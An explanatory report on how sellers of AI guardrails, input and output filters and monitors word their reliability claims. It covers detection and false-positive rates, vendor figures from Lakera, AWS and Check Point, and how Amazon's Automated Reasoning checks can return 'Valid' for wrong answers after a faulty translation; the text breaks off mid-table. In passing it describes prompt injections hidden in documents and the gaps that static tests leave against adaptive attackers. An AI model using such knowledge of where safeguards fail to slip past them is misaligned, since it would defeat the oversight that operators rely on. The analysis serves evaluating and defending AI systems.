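# Absolute and Probabilistic Reliability Claims in the Marketing of AI Safety Products

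## What guardrails, filters and monitors do, and how their errors are counted

AI safety products are programs that companies sell to keep AI systems, mostly the large language models behind chatbots, from doing harm. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, but the training is imperfect, so businesses that offer a model to customers often add other software around it. Some sellers of this software promise that it stops attacks, while others advertise its reliability as a percentage. To judge either kind of claim, a buyer has to know where the product sits in the system and which of its errors the seller counted.

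A guardrail is software outside a language model that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block, change or flag them. Guardrails that check inputs are called input filters, and those that check outputs are called output filters. A monitor checks an AI system's outputs or actions and raises alerts, often after the fact.

### One request through a deployed assistant

Suppose a travel company runs a booking assistant on its website. A traveller asks it to move a flight to Friday and attaches the airline's confirmation as a PDF.

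Before the model receives anything, the company's application sends the text to an input filter. The filter gets the message and, if the company has set it up that way, the text of the attachment, but it may get nothing else. Google Cloud's Model Armor, for instance, inspects each prompt and each response separately and keeps no history of the conversation, according to its *Model Armor overview*. An input filter can let the message through, remove part of it (a credit card number, say) or block it. When Amazon's product blocks a message, the traveller gets a prewritten reply and the service discards any work the model has done, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

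If the message passes, a plain chatbot would write its answer, but this assistant first has to look up the booking and change it by sending instructions to other programs. A system that acts this way is called an agent. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers two more checkpoints for agents, both still labelled as previews. They cover the tool call, which is the action and data the agent proposes to send to another program, and the tool response, which is the content that comes back.

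The output filter then checks the model's reply before the traveller sees it. It has the finished text, so it can detect harm that nobody could have found in the request. Amazon's version either replaces the whole reply with a standard message or masks the sensitive parts.

A monitor works from records of conversations and the actions taken in them. It can cover many conversations, but it cannot unsend a reply, and somebody has to act on its alerts. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a tool for doing so, the "AI Kill Switch", which the security company CrowdStrike announced in November 2026. Administrators use it to shut down an agent by hand, cut its network access and keep it from starting again.

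Often a single setting determines whether a product acts as a guardrail or a monitor. In "inspect only" mode, Google's Model Armor logs violations but lets the text through, and Google advises customers to start there. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes an equivalent "detect mode," in which customers can study the errors before they let the product block anything. The product covered in Check Point's *Introduction to AI Agent Security*, formerly Lakera Guard, flags threats, and the customer chooses whether the application blocks the exchange or only logs it. A product can therefore detect an attack without stopping it. An advertised detection rate measures flags, and the buyer's configuration determines how many of those flags lead to blocks.

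Two kinds of attack dominate the advertising. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user tries to make a model break its own rules. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text a model will read, to turn the model against its user or operator. The traveller could type a jailbreak, while an injection would be in the PDF, and the traveller might not know about it. Microsoft makes the same distinction, based on who the attacker is and where the attack enters, and calls the two kinds "user prompt attacks" (formerly "jailbreak risk detection") and "document attacks". Others use the terms more loosely. Google defines prompt injection as special commands within the prompt, whoever wrote them, so a vendor's figure for "prompt injection" may include users' own attempts.

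### Who sells these products and who buys them

The big cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell guardrails alongside the models they host. Security companies and start-ups sell the rest. On November 20, 2026, the online directory Agent Security Index listed 102 tools for securing AI agents and classed 17 of them as guardrails or prompt-injection firewalls. The October 2026 update of *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), by the vendor Prompt Security, counted 457 vendors across a wider field.

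AI security companies change owners quickly. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI for $650 million and F5's of CalypsoAI for $180 million, among others. Check Point agreed to buy Lakera in September 2025, the same day CrowdStrike announced that it was buying Pangea, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025). Two more deals followed in August 2026, covered in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) and *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). In November, CrowdStrike bought Fiddler AI, whose software filters malicious prompts and harmful output. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, told Zorz (2026), in *Several AI security market categories are headed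 for bigger platforms*, that the stand-alone prompt-injection detector is "on borrowed time". Care expects it to be absorbed into network gateways and the model providers' own guardrails. These changes make claims harder to check, because a test result may carry a product name that no longer exists.

The buyers are organisations that run AI models in their own products or offices, and their security departments are often responsible for AI security. TechInformed reports a survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals from early 2026 in which 44% named the chief information security officer or the security team as primarily accountable for AI security risk. Only 17% had broadly deployed controls such as input validation and output filtering. For their main investment in the coming year, 37% planned to consolidate around platform vendors they already used, while 20% favoured specialist AI security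 tools. Check Point published the survey and could gain sales from the finding that most companies lack such controls.

### From a score to a verdict

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, sorts them by mechanism. Some apply fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden patterns, some use a statistical model trained for the purpose, and others use a second language model as a judge. Rules work well for things with a fixed format, like card numbers. But people can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, so developers mostly use classifiers to detect them. Classifiers are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort text into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless".

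A classifier typically scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the product flags any text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent messages, and raising it does the reverse. The chosen threshold is called the detector's operating point, and it determines both how many attacks the detector misses and how many innocent messages it flags.

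Vendors usually offer a few named levels instead of a number, and the names can mislead. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" is the strictest filter strength and blocks content that the classifier rates as harmful with high, medium or low confidence. In Google's Model Armor, "High" is the most lenient level because it refers to how high the classifier's confidence must be before it flags content.

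Check Point's *Policies* gives the clearest published example of the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Its four levels range from L1, "lenient", with very few false alarms, to L4, "paranoid", with very few misses but more false alarms. The default is L4, and Check Point tells customers to configure their own policies to avoid a high false-positive rate. The product can therefore be truthfully described as having few false alarms or few misses, but it cannot have both at the same setting.

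A language model acting as judge may have no numerical threshold, but changing the wording of its instructions has the same effect as moving one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports results for four versions of a judge's instructions on the same 10,054 prompts. The share of hidden injections that the judge caught ranged from 11% to 93%, while the share of harmless prompts it flagged rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

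Researchers who want a fair comparison therefore fix one error rate and measure the other. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, limits false alarms to 5% of harmless prompts, then to 1%, and compares how many attacks the detectors catch at each limit.

### The four outcomes and the rates built from them

Every input in a test is either harmful or harmless, and the product either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes.

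| | Product flags it | Product lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful input | True positive (TP), a catch | False negative (FN), a miss |
| Harmless input | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN), a correct pass |

All the usual measures are fractions of these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of harmful inputs does the product catch? |
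| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − detection rate | What share of harmful inputs gets through? |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of harmless inputs does it wrongly flag? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of its alarms is correct? |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | What share of all its verdicts is correct? |

Research papers also call the detection rate "recall" or the "true-positive rate".

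Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to misread, though it sounds the most complete. For example, two hypothetical products might be tested on the same 1,000 inputs, 100 harmful and 900 harmless.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs caught (of 100) | 95 | 55 |
| Harmless inputs flagged (of 900) | 45 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.6% |
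| Precision | 68% | 92% |

Both products give 950 correct verdicts, so both sellers can advertise 95% accuracy, but Product B lets through nine times as many attacks. A program that never flagged anything would still score 90% on this test, because nine in ten inputs are harmless. Precision also depends on the mix of inputs, and it falls when attacks are rarer than in the test.

The counts also depend on what the tester decides is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 such products and general-purpose models, labels an innocent question wrapped in a jailbreak as harmless because it tests for harmful intent. If a product flags the question, the benchmark counts a false alarm. A tester who wanted to catch every jailbreak attempt, whatever the question inside, would count the same flag as a correct detection, and the product would score much better.

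Wang and colleagues distinguish a guardrail's miss rate, which is the share of jailbreaks that pass it, from the attack success rate, which counts only the cases where the model then produces something harmful. If a guardrail misses 20 jailbreaks in 100 and the model itself refuses 15 of those, the attack success rate is 5%. A seller could then advertise 95% protection for a guardrail with a miss rate of 20%. That figure would be correct for the guardrail and that model together, but it would be lower with a model that refuses less.

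Two filters in a row raise a similar problem, because attacks that get past the first may also be harder for the second to catch. The second filter's detection rate therefore has to be measured on those attacks, not on attacks in general. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) counts an attack as detected if either the input filter or the output filter catches it, and also reports the share of the input filter's misses that the output filter caught. If the input filter misses 10% of attacks and the output filter catches 60% of those, the pair misses 10% × 40%, or 4%, of all attacks.

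### Fixed lists, live opponents and two kinds of claim

Most published rates come from static tests, which run a product on a fixed list of inputs that someone wrote before examining the product. In BELLS-O, which is one such test, Waibl and colleagues left out attacks that a program optimises against a particular target and attacks spread over several messages. Comparisons rely on static tests because they are easy to repeat and give every product the same inputs.

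An adaptive attacker watches what a defence blocks and changes approach in response, which a test using a fixed list of attacks cannot reproduce. *Beyond AUROC* assumes an attacker who submits published jailbreak prompts without tuning them against the detector, and it treats one who does tune them as a stronger threat outside its scope. A miss rate from a static test is therefore best read as the rate for people who use known attacks without adjusting them.

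An absolute advertising claim states that a product always works or never fails, with no rate or condition attached. An invented example is "ShieldBot stops every jailbreak," which one confirmed miss would make false. A probabilistic claim states that a product works at a given rate, under conditions that the seller may or may not state. "ShieldBot catches 98% of jailbreaks" leaves the conditions out. A fuller version would be "At its default setting, ShieldBot version 3 caught 98% of 2,000 published jailbreak prompts and flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary customer messages." A single miss would not refute either version, but only the fuller one includes enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

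Error rates also depend on which version of a product was tested. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails automatically and recommends that customers keep testing them, and Check Point updates the base models of its cloud service daily. A rate measured in the spring may describe software that no customer was running by the autumn.

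## What vendors say about reliability, word by word

Few real advertisements are as plain as the two ShieldBot examples. Vendors mix verbs, percentages and qualifiers, and words such as "up to" or "helps" can change the meaning of a claim.

The table below sorts fifteen statements by their wording. Amazon's come from its product page, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (as of April 2026), and a notice, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025). Lakera, whose product Check Point now sells, made the most. Its statements come from its home page (as of November 2026), its product page *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* (as of May 2026), its data sheet *AI Agent Security* (2026), and the notes to its autumn 2025 release. Check Point (2025) made one more when it announced its purchase of Lakera. The rest come from the smaller vendors NeuralTrust and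 Alice, and from IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*.

Each statement in the table is an example of a particular phrasing. The statements are not a random sample, and none comes from Microsoft, Google, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks or NVIDIA, so the table does not measure how common each phrasing is or how those five companies advertise.

| Form | Wording or figure | Seller and date |
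|---|---|---|
| Unconditional verb | "Stop AI Attacks" | Lakera, November 2026 |
| Unconditional verb | "Prevent prompt injections, data leakage, and jailbreaks" | Lakera, November 2026 |
| Superlative | "The world's most advanced prompt defense solution" | Lakera, May 2026 |
| Superlative | "the most accurate and robust in the market" | Lakera, May 2026 |
| Superlative with a figure | "highest precision (0.890)" | Alice, undated |
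| Ceiling | "up to 88% of harmful multi modal content" | AWS, April 2026 |
| Ceiling | "up to 99% accuracy" | AWS, April 2026 |
| Best case for an error rate | False positives "as low as 0.1-0.2%" | Lakera, autumn 2025 |
| Bare percentage | "99.8% Detection Accuracy" | Lakera, 2026 |
| Bare percentage, as a floor | "detection rates above 98 percent" | Check Point, September 2025 |
| Relative reduction | "Reduce risks by 3–4 orders of magnitude" | Lakera, November 2026 |
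| Percentage with a named test | 97.7% "PINT Score" | Lakera, May 2026 |
| Percentage with a stated test | 86% and 85% on GuardBench | IBM Research, undated |
| Percentage with a stated test | 92% detection and 2.3% false positives on 21,600 prompts | NeuralTrust, July 2026 |
| Hedged verb | "helping detect and prevent unintended disclosure" | AWS, November 2025 |

### What each form commits the seller to

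Lakera's slogan "Stop AI Attacks" is true of any filter that stops some attacks if "stop" is meant loosely, as when people say that a lock stops burglars, but taken literally it claims that the product stops every attack. Lakera does not say which it means. It adds that customers can prevent attacks "before they impact your business", which is true only for customers who have set the product to block threats rather than just log them.

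A superlative is true only if the product beats all its rivals on a measure that fits the adjective. No measure fits "advanced." Accuracy can be measured, but Lakera attributes "most accurate and robust in the market" to its customers, so its statement is true as long as customers have said this. Alice's "highest precision" is easier to check. Its product scored 0.890 in its own comparison, so the claim is true if every other product there scored lower. At that precision, 11 of every 100 alarms are false.

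A claim to be the only product of its kind can go out of date without anyone editing it. In April 2024, AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters* called the product the only one from a major cloud provider that let customers build safety and privacy protections "in a single solution". By April 2026, AWS had dropped "in a single solution" from the claim and added "truthfulness" to the list of protections. Google and Microsoft also sell guardrails, so the claim now depends on whether either company's products cover safety, privacy and truthfulness, and a rival's next release could make it false.

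"Up to" gives a maximum but no minimum. If a filter caught 99% of one category of harmful content and 60% of five others, "up to 99%" would be true of it. (Amazon's 99% figure is for its Automated Reasoning checks, a separate feature that tests a model's answers against logical rules.) Amazon's 88% figure could come from any of 36 combinations, because its content filters cover six categories, for both text and images, at low, medium or high strength. AWS does not say which combination reached 88%. Amazon is also admitting that at least 12% of harmful content gets through even in the best case, since 88% is the maximum.

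Vendors use "as low as" in the same way for false alarms. Lakera reports a false alarm rate of 0.1–0.2% for models it has tuned to a particular customer's data, so a customer without that tuning might see a higher rate.

Check Point's "above 98 percent" is a minimum, which makes it a stronger kind of claim. If it covered all attacks, one sound test with a result of 95 percent would refute it. But Check Point named no test, and it could always reply that the 95 percent result included attacks the claim was never meant to cover.

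"99.8% Detection Accuracy" gives an exact figure, but it could mean either the share of attacks detected or the share of all verdicts that are correct. The product misses 2 attacks in 1,000 if it means the first, but if it means the second, the miss rate depends on how many attacks the test contained. Lakera's customer guide, *Baselining Performance Metrics*, gives an example with 50 injections and 950 harmless prompts, and explains that harmless prompts also far outnumber attacks in real traffic. The detector misses two injections and wrongly flags three harmless prompts, so it is 99.5% accurate but catches 96% of the injections.

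The 99.8% accuracy in Lakera's data sheet allows two errors in 1,000 prompts. If 50 of those prompts were injections and both errors were misses, the detection rate would again be 96%. If only 10 were injections, it would be 80%. The data sheet's other figure, false positives below 0.5%, would hold in both cases.

"3–4 orders of magnitude" means a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If "risks" means the number of attacks that get through, the product would have to catch between 99.9% and 99.99% of attacks. A detection rate of 99.8% cuts the number that get through by a factor of 500, and a rate of 98% cuts it by a factor of 50. So either Lakera means something else by "risks", or the claim goes well beyond the detection figures that Lakera and Check Point publish.

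A seller who gives a percentage and names the test claims much less, only that the product got this result on this test. The result may not hold for a buyer's own traffic, but an outsider knows what to dispute. Another advantage of IBM's figures is that IBM did not choose the questions. According to IBM Research, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre assembled GuardBench from 40 datasets. The IBM and NeuralTrust figures are lower than 99.8%, but tests differ in difficulty, so this is not evidence that the products are worse. A seller who uses a hard public test may still look worse to a buyer comparing percentages than one who names no test.

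"Helps" commits a vendor to the least, because even a filter that catches one attack in a hundred helps to prevent attacks. The word can be accurate, since a guardrail shares the work with the model's own refusals and the rest of the application. AWS uses it constantly. Its November 2025 notice about harmful content inside computer code uses "help safeguard", "help prevent" and "helping detect". The product page combines "helping" with "up to" in the phrase "helping customers block up to 88%", which commits the company to very little.

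### Three versions of Amazon's 88%

Amazon has published the 88% figure in three forms that mean different things. On 28 March 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) gave it as a share, stating that the filters help customers block up to 88% of harmful content in text and images. The longer launch post, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails image content filters provide industry-leading safeguards* (2025), gives the figure in its headline, introduction and conclusion, but does not name a dataset, a filter strength or a false-positive rate.

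Within about ten days, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* described the share as an accuracy figure, stating that the product "detects harmful multimodal content with up to 88% accuracy".

The third version is in AWS's *Build responsible AI applications with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, which AWS News (2025), an index of the company's posts, lists under 10 June 2025. HKU SPACE, a continuing-education school in Hong Kong, republished the text, and its copy describes the product as "blocking up to 88% more undesirable and harmful multimodal content". Amazon does not say what the 88% is compared with. By April 2026 the product page had the first version again.

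Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful items, and the model would refuse 400 of them without a guardrail. If the guardrail blocks 88% of harmful content, it blocks 880 items. If the guardrail and model together block 88% more than the model alone, they block 752 (400 × 1.88). A generous reader might take "88% more" to mean 88% of the 600 items the model lets through, which would bring the total to 928. On the ordinary reading of "88% more", the claim cannot be true for a model that refuses more than about 530 items on its own, because the total would exceed 1,000.

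The accuracy version of the claim does not determine how much harmful content the product blocks. On a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless items, 88% accuracy means 120 errors. If all 120 were misses, the product would catch 76% of the harmful items and wrongly flag none of the harmless ones. If all were false alarms, it would catch every harmful item and wrongly flag 24% of the harmless ones.

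All three sentences could be true if Amazon had run three tests and got 88% each time, but careless rewriting is a likelier explanation. In April 2024, AWS advertised blocking "as much as 85% more harmful content" than the protection built into "some foundation models", without naming the models. BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024) repeated the 85% figure that July, along with a claim that the product filters over 75% of "hallucinated" responses, meaning answers that the model made up. The June 2025 post makes both claims in the same order, but changes 85 to 88 and omits the comparison. It looks as if somebody put the new number into the old sentence. Nothing suggests an intent to deceive, but a buyer who copied the figure from the June post into a risk assessment would have recorded a different claim from one who used the March post.

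Amazon words one comparison more carefully. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* reports that "according to our tests" the new Standard tier of the company's filters improves the detection rate by more than 15%. This identifies the measure and who did the testing, but a buyer would still need to know the starting rate. A 15% relative gain would raise the detection rate from 60% to 69%, or from 80% to 92%.

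### Lakera's numbers and its superlatives

Lakera's product page puts 97.7% and 0.16% beside "the world's most advanced" and "Best Prompt Defense", which makes the numbers look like proof of the superlatives. The first number is a score on the Prompt Injection Test (PINT), a benchmark of 3,007 English inputs that Lakera built. The page doesn't say what share of attacks the product misses. That share can't be assumed to be the remaining 2.3%, because the test inputs include ordinary chat messages and documents as well as attacks.

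The benchmark gives the superlatives some support. Lakera's *PINT Benchmark* lists Lakera Guard first with 98.1%, from June 2024, and Amazon's guardrails second with 92.8%, from February 2025. This is not enough to establish that Lakera Guard is the "most accurate in the market", because the table covers only some products, the test is Lakera's own, and the top two results are eight months apart.

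Over about fourteen months Lakera and Check Point advertised several other figures for what appears to be the same line of products.

| Source and date | On attacks | On harmless inputs | Condition given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point, September 2025 | Detection above 98% | Below 0.5% flagged | None |
| Lakera, autumn 2025 | None | As low as 0.1–0.2% | After tuning to a customer's data |
| Lakera, May 2026 | 97.7% PINT score | 0.16% | A named test for the first figure only |
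| Lakera, 2026 data sheet | 99.8% "detection accuracy" | Below 0.5% | None |
| Lakera, November 2026 | "3–4 orders of magnitude" less risk | 0.01% | "Production" |

The highest false-positive figure is up to fifty times the lowest. All of them could be correct, because versions, customers and settings differ, but a buyer cannot tell which would apply. The setting matters most. Check Point's default setting is L4, the strictest level, but none of these figures comes with a level. On another marketing page, under the heading "How Lakera stops the attacks", a sample configuration for customers to copy sets the detector for prompt attacks to L1, the most lenient.

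### The same companies in their manuals and contracts

Vendors write more cautiously for the engineers who install a product. On its marketing page, AWS invites customers to redact personal information "to protect privacy". The AWS manual, *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, explains that this masking depends on "probabilistic detection", which means it will miss some names and numbers. The manual tells customers to experiment with configurations and benchmark them before use.

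Check Point is even more open about its products' limits. *AI Guardrails* describes lists that customers can use to temporarily override false alarms and misses while they wait for a better model, and adds that these lists can themselves open security gaps. *Prompt Defense* sets out what the detector does not try to catch. The detector flags text that tries to trick a model or override its instructions, so it lets through a plain request that the operator does not want, such as asking for a joke. It also lets through a plain request for a secret that the operator has given the model, because Check Point holds that operators should not give models secrets. Check Point recommends using the product alongside other guardrails and a carefully written system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). These limits do not directly contradict the slogan "Prevent prompt injections,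 data leakage, and jailbreaks", but they narrow it considerably.

The manuals also describe how buyers can get their own numbers. Besides the worked example, Lakera's guide explains how to run the detector on a customer's labelled data. Check Point offers a simulator that shows how much of a customer's past traffic each of the four levels would have flagged. The simulator cannot show how many of those flags would have been correct, because someone has to read the messages to determine that.

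Check Point's *Terms of Service* do not include the reliability claims. Customers get the company's cloud services "as is", with no warranty that the services will meet their requirements or run free of errors. Check Point limits its liability to the licence fee it received for the subscription that caused the damage. Such terms are common in software contracts, so they are not a sign that this product is unusually weak.

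In its contract, Check Point promises commercially reasonable efforts to keep "AI Application Security" available for 99.5% of each month, the lowest target among the services it lists. That allows about three and a half hours of outage in a 30-day month. If availability falls below the target, the customer can ask for three extra days of service, or ten if it falls below 99%, up to a month's worth a year. The terms set no detection rate and offer no credit for missed attacks, so the customer has no such remedy if the product falls short of the advertised 99.8%.

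Disclaimers cover the marketing material too. In its website's *Terms of service* (2023), Lakera declines to warrant that information on the site is complete, accurate or reliable, and generally limits its liability to 1,000 Swiss francs a year. The Amazon post with "88% more" ends by stating that AWS does not guarantee "a particular outcome or result" from the post's guidance. How much such clauses protect a vendor against a false advertising claim depends on local law.

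### Vendors that publish their weak results

NeuralTrust, which sells guardrail models, published by far the most detailed figures of the companies in the sample. Its headline result for jailbreaks, 92% detection with 2.3% false positives, comes from a July 2026 test on 10,800 jailbreaks and 10,800 harmless prompts in nine languages. NeuralTrust states the detection threshold it used and gives results at two other thresholds. It also reports that detection ranged from 75% to 99% across families of attack and from 85% to 95% across languages. It concedes that it built the test around its own categories, which gives it a "home-field advantage" over the Amazon and Microsoft products it ran on the same prompts.

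NeuralTrust is less careful in the summary at the top than in the tables below it. It claims to lead Amazon by 18 percentage points "at matched false-positive rates", but in NeuralTrust's own results, Amazon's filter flagged 0.0% of harmless prompts and NeuralTrust's flagged 2.3%, or 2.1% at its least sensitive setting. Some of the lead may therefore come from NeuralTrust's filter being more likely to flag things in general. The summary also includes a detection rate of 99.8% for instructions hidden in documents and web pages. NeuralTrust explains only further down that this test was in English and used held-back examples from the same collection as the training data, which usually makes a test easier.

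Director-AI, a small project, is more restrained. Its *PINT Replication Packet* prepares the software for Lakera's benchmark but rules out advertising a score until the project has an official run or approved access to the test data, which Lakera keeps private.

Sellers have reasons to keep claims short. A headline has no room for a test report, and a reader who wants thresholds can find the manual, where Amazon and Check Point both discuss errors. Many buyers work in security and are already used to imperfect filters. Check Point models its four levels on a scheme for web firewalls, so a security engineer may well recognise the trade-off. Dropbox, a customer quoted on Lakera's home page, worked with the company to improve its detection of malicious prompts and sent it "some interesting false positives", according to Dropbox's *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs*. A buyer like that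 will not take "Stop AI Attacks" for a guarantee, but many smaller firms lack the engineers Dropbox has to test a filter.

The argument is also a better defense of slogans than of numbers. An experienced buyer knows to discount "stop", but experience doesn't tell them what "99.8% Detection Accuracy" measured, or at which setting. Lack of space doesn't explain why a vendor would omit one of the two error rates either, since NeuralTrust's "92% detection rate, 2.3% false-positive rate" takes six words.

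## Claims of proof, guarantee and complete prevention

An absolute claim about a safety product can be true. If a company never connects its assistant to an email account, it can promise that the assistant will never send an email, because sending an email is exactly defined. Most guardrails are designed to detect things that have no exact definition, such as harmful intent, so a seller who wants to offer proof must first replace the vague target with a precise one.

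Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, compares a model's answers with a company's written rules on subjects such as refunds or mortgages. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS, 6 August 2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules, "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations, and "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The guarantee and the accuracy figure are compatible only if they describe different parts of the product, because Amazon would have no reason to give a figure below 100% if the guarantee covered all of it.

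### From a policy document to a proof

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), written by the product's developers, describes a two-stage design. A later version under the same title (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives the details. In the first stage, a customer uploads a policy document, and a language model translates it passage by passage into variables and logical rules. The customer can inspect, test and correct the rules, but does not have to.

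The second stage begins when the assistant answers a question. Language models translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, then checks them against the rules. The verdict is "Valid" if the rules and premises make the conclusion certain, "Invalid" if they make it impossible, and "Satisfiable" if it could be true or false. Other verdicts cover premises that contradict the rules, text that is too complex, and text that the models cannot translate consistently.

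The solver's step can carry a real guarantee, because it covers every case the rules allow instead of a sample, and a separate theorem prover can check the result. An and colleagues give the example of a park's price list. A visitor over 65 asks whether $35.40 is enough for a visit in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly says no. The visit costs $35.75 with the senior discount alone, so the answer looks right, and two older language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted it. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using them reduces the discount, but the solver found that a visitor who buys 15 credits pays $35.34 in all.

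But that result depends on how one reads the price list, which says the park charges 10% tax on "the final expense". An and colleagues take this to mean the $32.13 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the $38.13 admission fee before credits, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot's "no" would be correct. A solver cannot determine which reading the park intended. AWS itself tells financial firms that automated reasoning needs precise rules and cannot handle ambiguous situations.

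### How a valid proof can support a wrong answer

Suppose the travel company with the booking assistant has this rule: customers who cancel within 14 days of booking get a full refund, unless the flight leaves within 7 days. A correct translation has two parts:

- If the customer cancels within 14 days and the flight leaves in more than 7 days, the customer gets a refund.
- If the flight leaves within 7 days, the customer gets no refund.

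Now suppose the language model drops the "unless" clause and produces only the rule that a customer who cancels within 14 days gets a refund. A traveller who booked yesterday for a flight tomorrow asks to cancel, and the assistant says they will get a full refund. The solver receives the premise that the traveller is cancelling within 14 days and derives the refund from the rule. Every step of the proof is correct and the solver returns "Valid", but the answer is wrong. With the correct rules, the solver would have returned "Invalid".

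The translation of the answer can also be wrong. If the traveller writes "I leave on Friday", meaning tomorrow, and the models translate it as Friday of next week, the solver will approve the refund even if the rules are correct.

Amazon guards against this by having three language models translate each answer separately. The solver compares their translations, and at the default setting all three must agree. The comparison may catch a misread date, but it cannot catch the missing "unless" because the solver tests all three translations against the same faulty rule.

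An and colleagues met a similar problem in a real document, Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first states a broad rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and gives the exceptions later. The software translated the rule as if it had no exceptions. It then returned the verdict "Impossible" for a test answer that correctly said a passenger whom the airline refused to board could get a refund. If the software had dropped a restriction instead of an exception, it could have approved a wrong answer.

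A proof also covers only the facts that the rules have variables for. AWS's manual for the product, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the checks may return "Valid". AWS adds that the checks do not protect against prompt injection and that they report findings but never block an answer.

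*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists common translation errors by language models, which include dropping or reversing a "not", confusing "all" with "some", and leaving out a premise. It also cites audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate logical reading. Models are improving, and the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) reports strong results for the leading reasoning models.

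Researchers have also found ways to check a translation. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026, *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*) translated Texas statutes into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. They treat agreement between the two logical versions as evidence that the translation is faithful, but agreement does not prove it. Clark and Katz compare each translation with the readings that a hand-built English grammar produces, and their program abstains when it cannot finish the comparison. It made almost no mistakes on the sentences it judged, but its certificates depend on the grammar's readings being right.

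*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) calls the guarantee from systems such as Amazon's checks "powerful but conditional". Amazon's announcements usually leave out the condition. AWS described its tools as "not guessing or predicting accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024). On 16 June 2026 it was still offering "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A week later, in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), it told customers that the quality of the results "depends on how well a policy is defined". A buyer needs to combine both June notices to get the accurate claim that the product can prove an answer follows from the rules if the rules and the translation are right.

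A conditional proof still has an advantage over an accuracy score. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *Position* that accuracy is an average over many outputs, so it does not show whether any particular output is correct, whereas a solver can certify each one. In their Sudoku example, one neural network solved 98.3% of the puzzles in its usual test but only 3.2% when the puzzles had fewer starting digits. A system that passed the digits to a solver never broke the rules, though it could still misread a digit in the picture and solve the wrong puzzle. Amazon's customers can also check the rules and the translation behind a verdict for mistakes, which they cannot do with a classifier's score.

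Some products use the language of proof without formally checking their answers. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) describes an Amazon research system for financial questions whose name stands for "Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence". The system puts logical rules into the model's prompt as guidance, and no solver checks the answers afterwards. It scored 94.7% for factual correctness, compared with 52.4% for a simpler system, but "verified" here means only that the model was given the rules.

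### What the 99% could mean

The August 2025 notice does not name the test behind its 99% figure. AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), contrasts the product with methods that assign probabilities, then lists an adjustable confidence threshold among the product's features. The closest figure to the advertised one is in the developers' own paper, where Bayless and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%. An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals.

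An and colleagues ran the product three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand. The wrong answers in the test included incomplete and contradictory ones.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Product approved ("Valid") | 169 | 10 |
| Product did not approve | 962 | 548 |
| Total | 1,131 | 558 |

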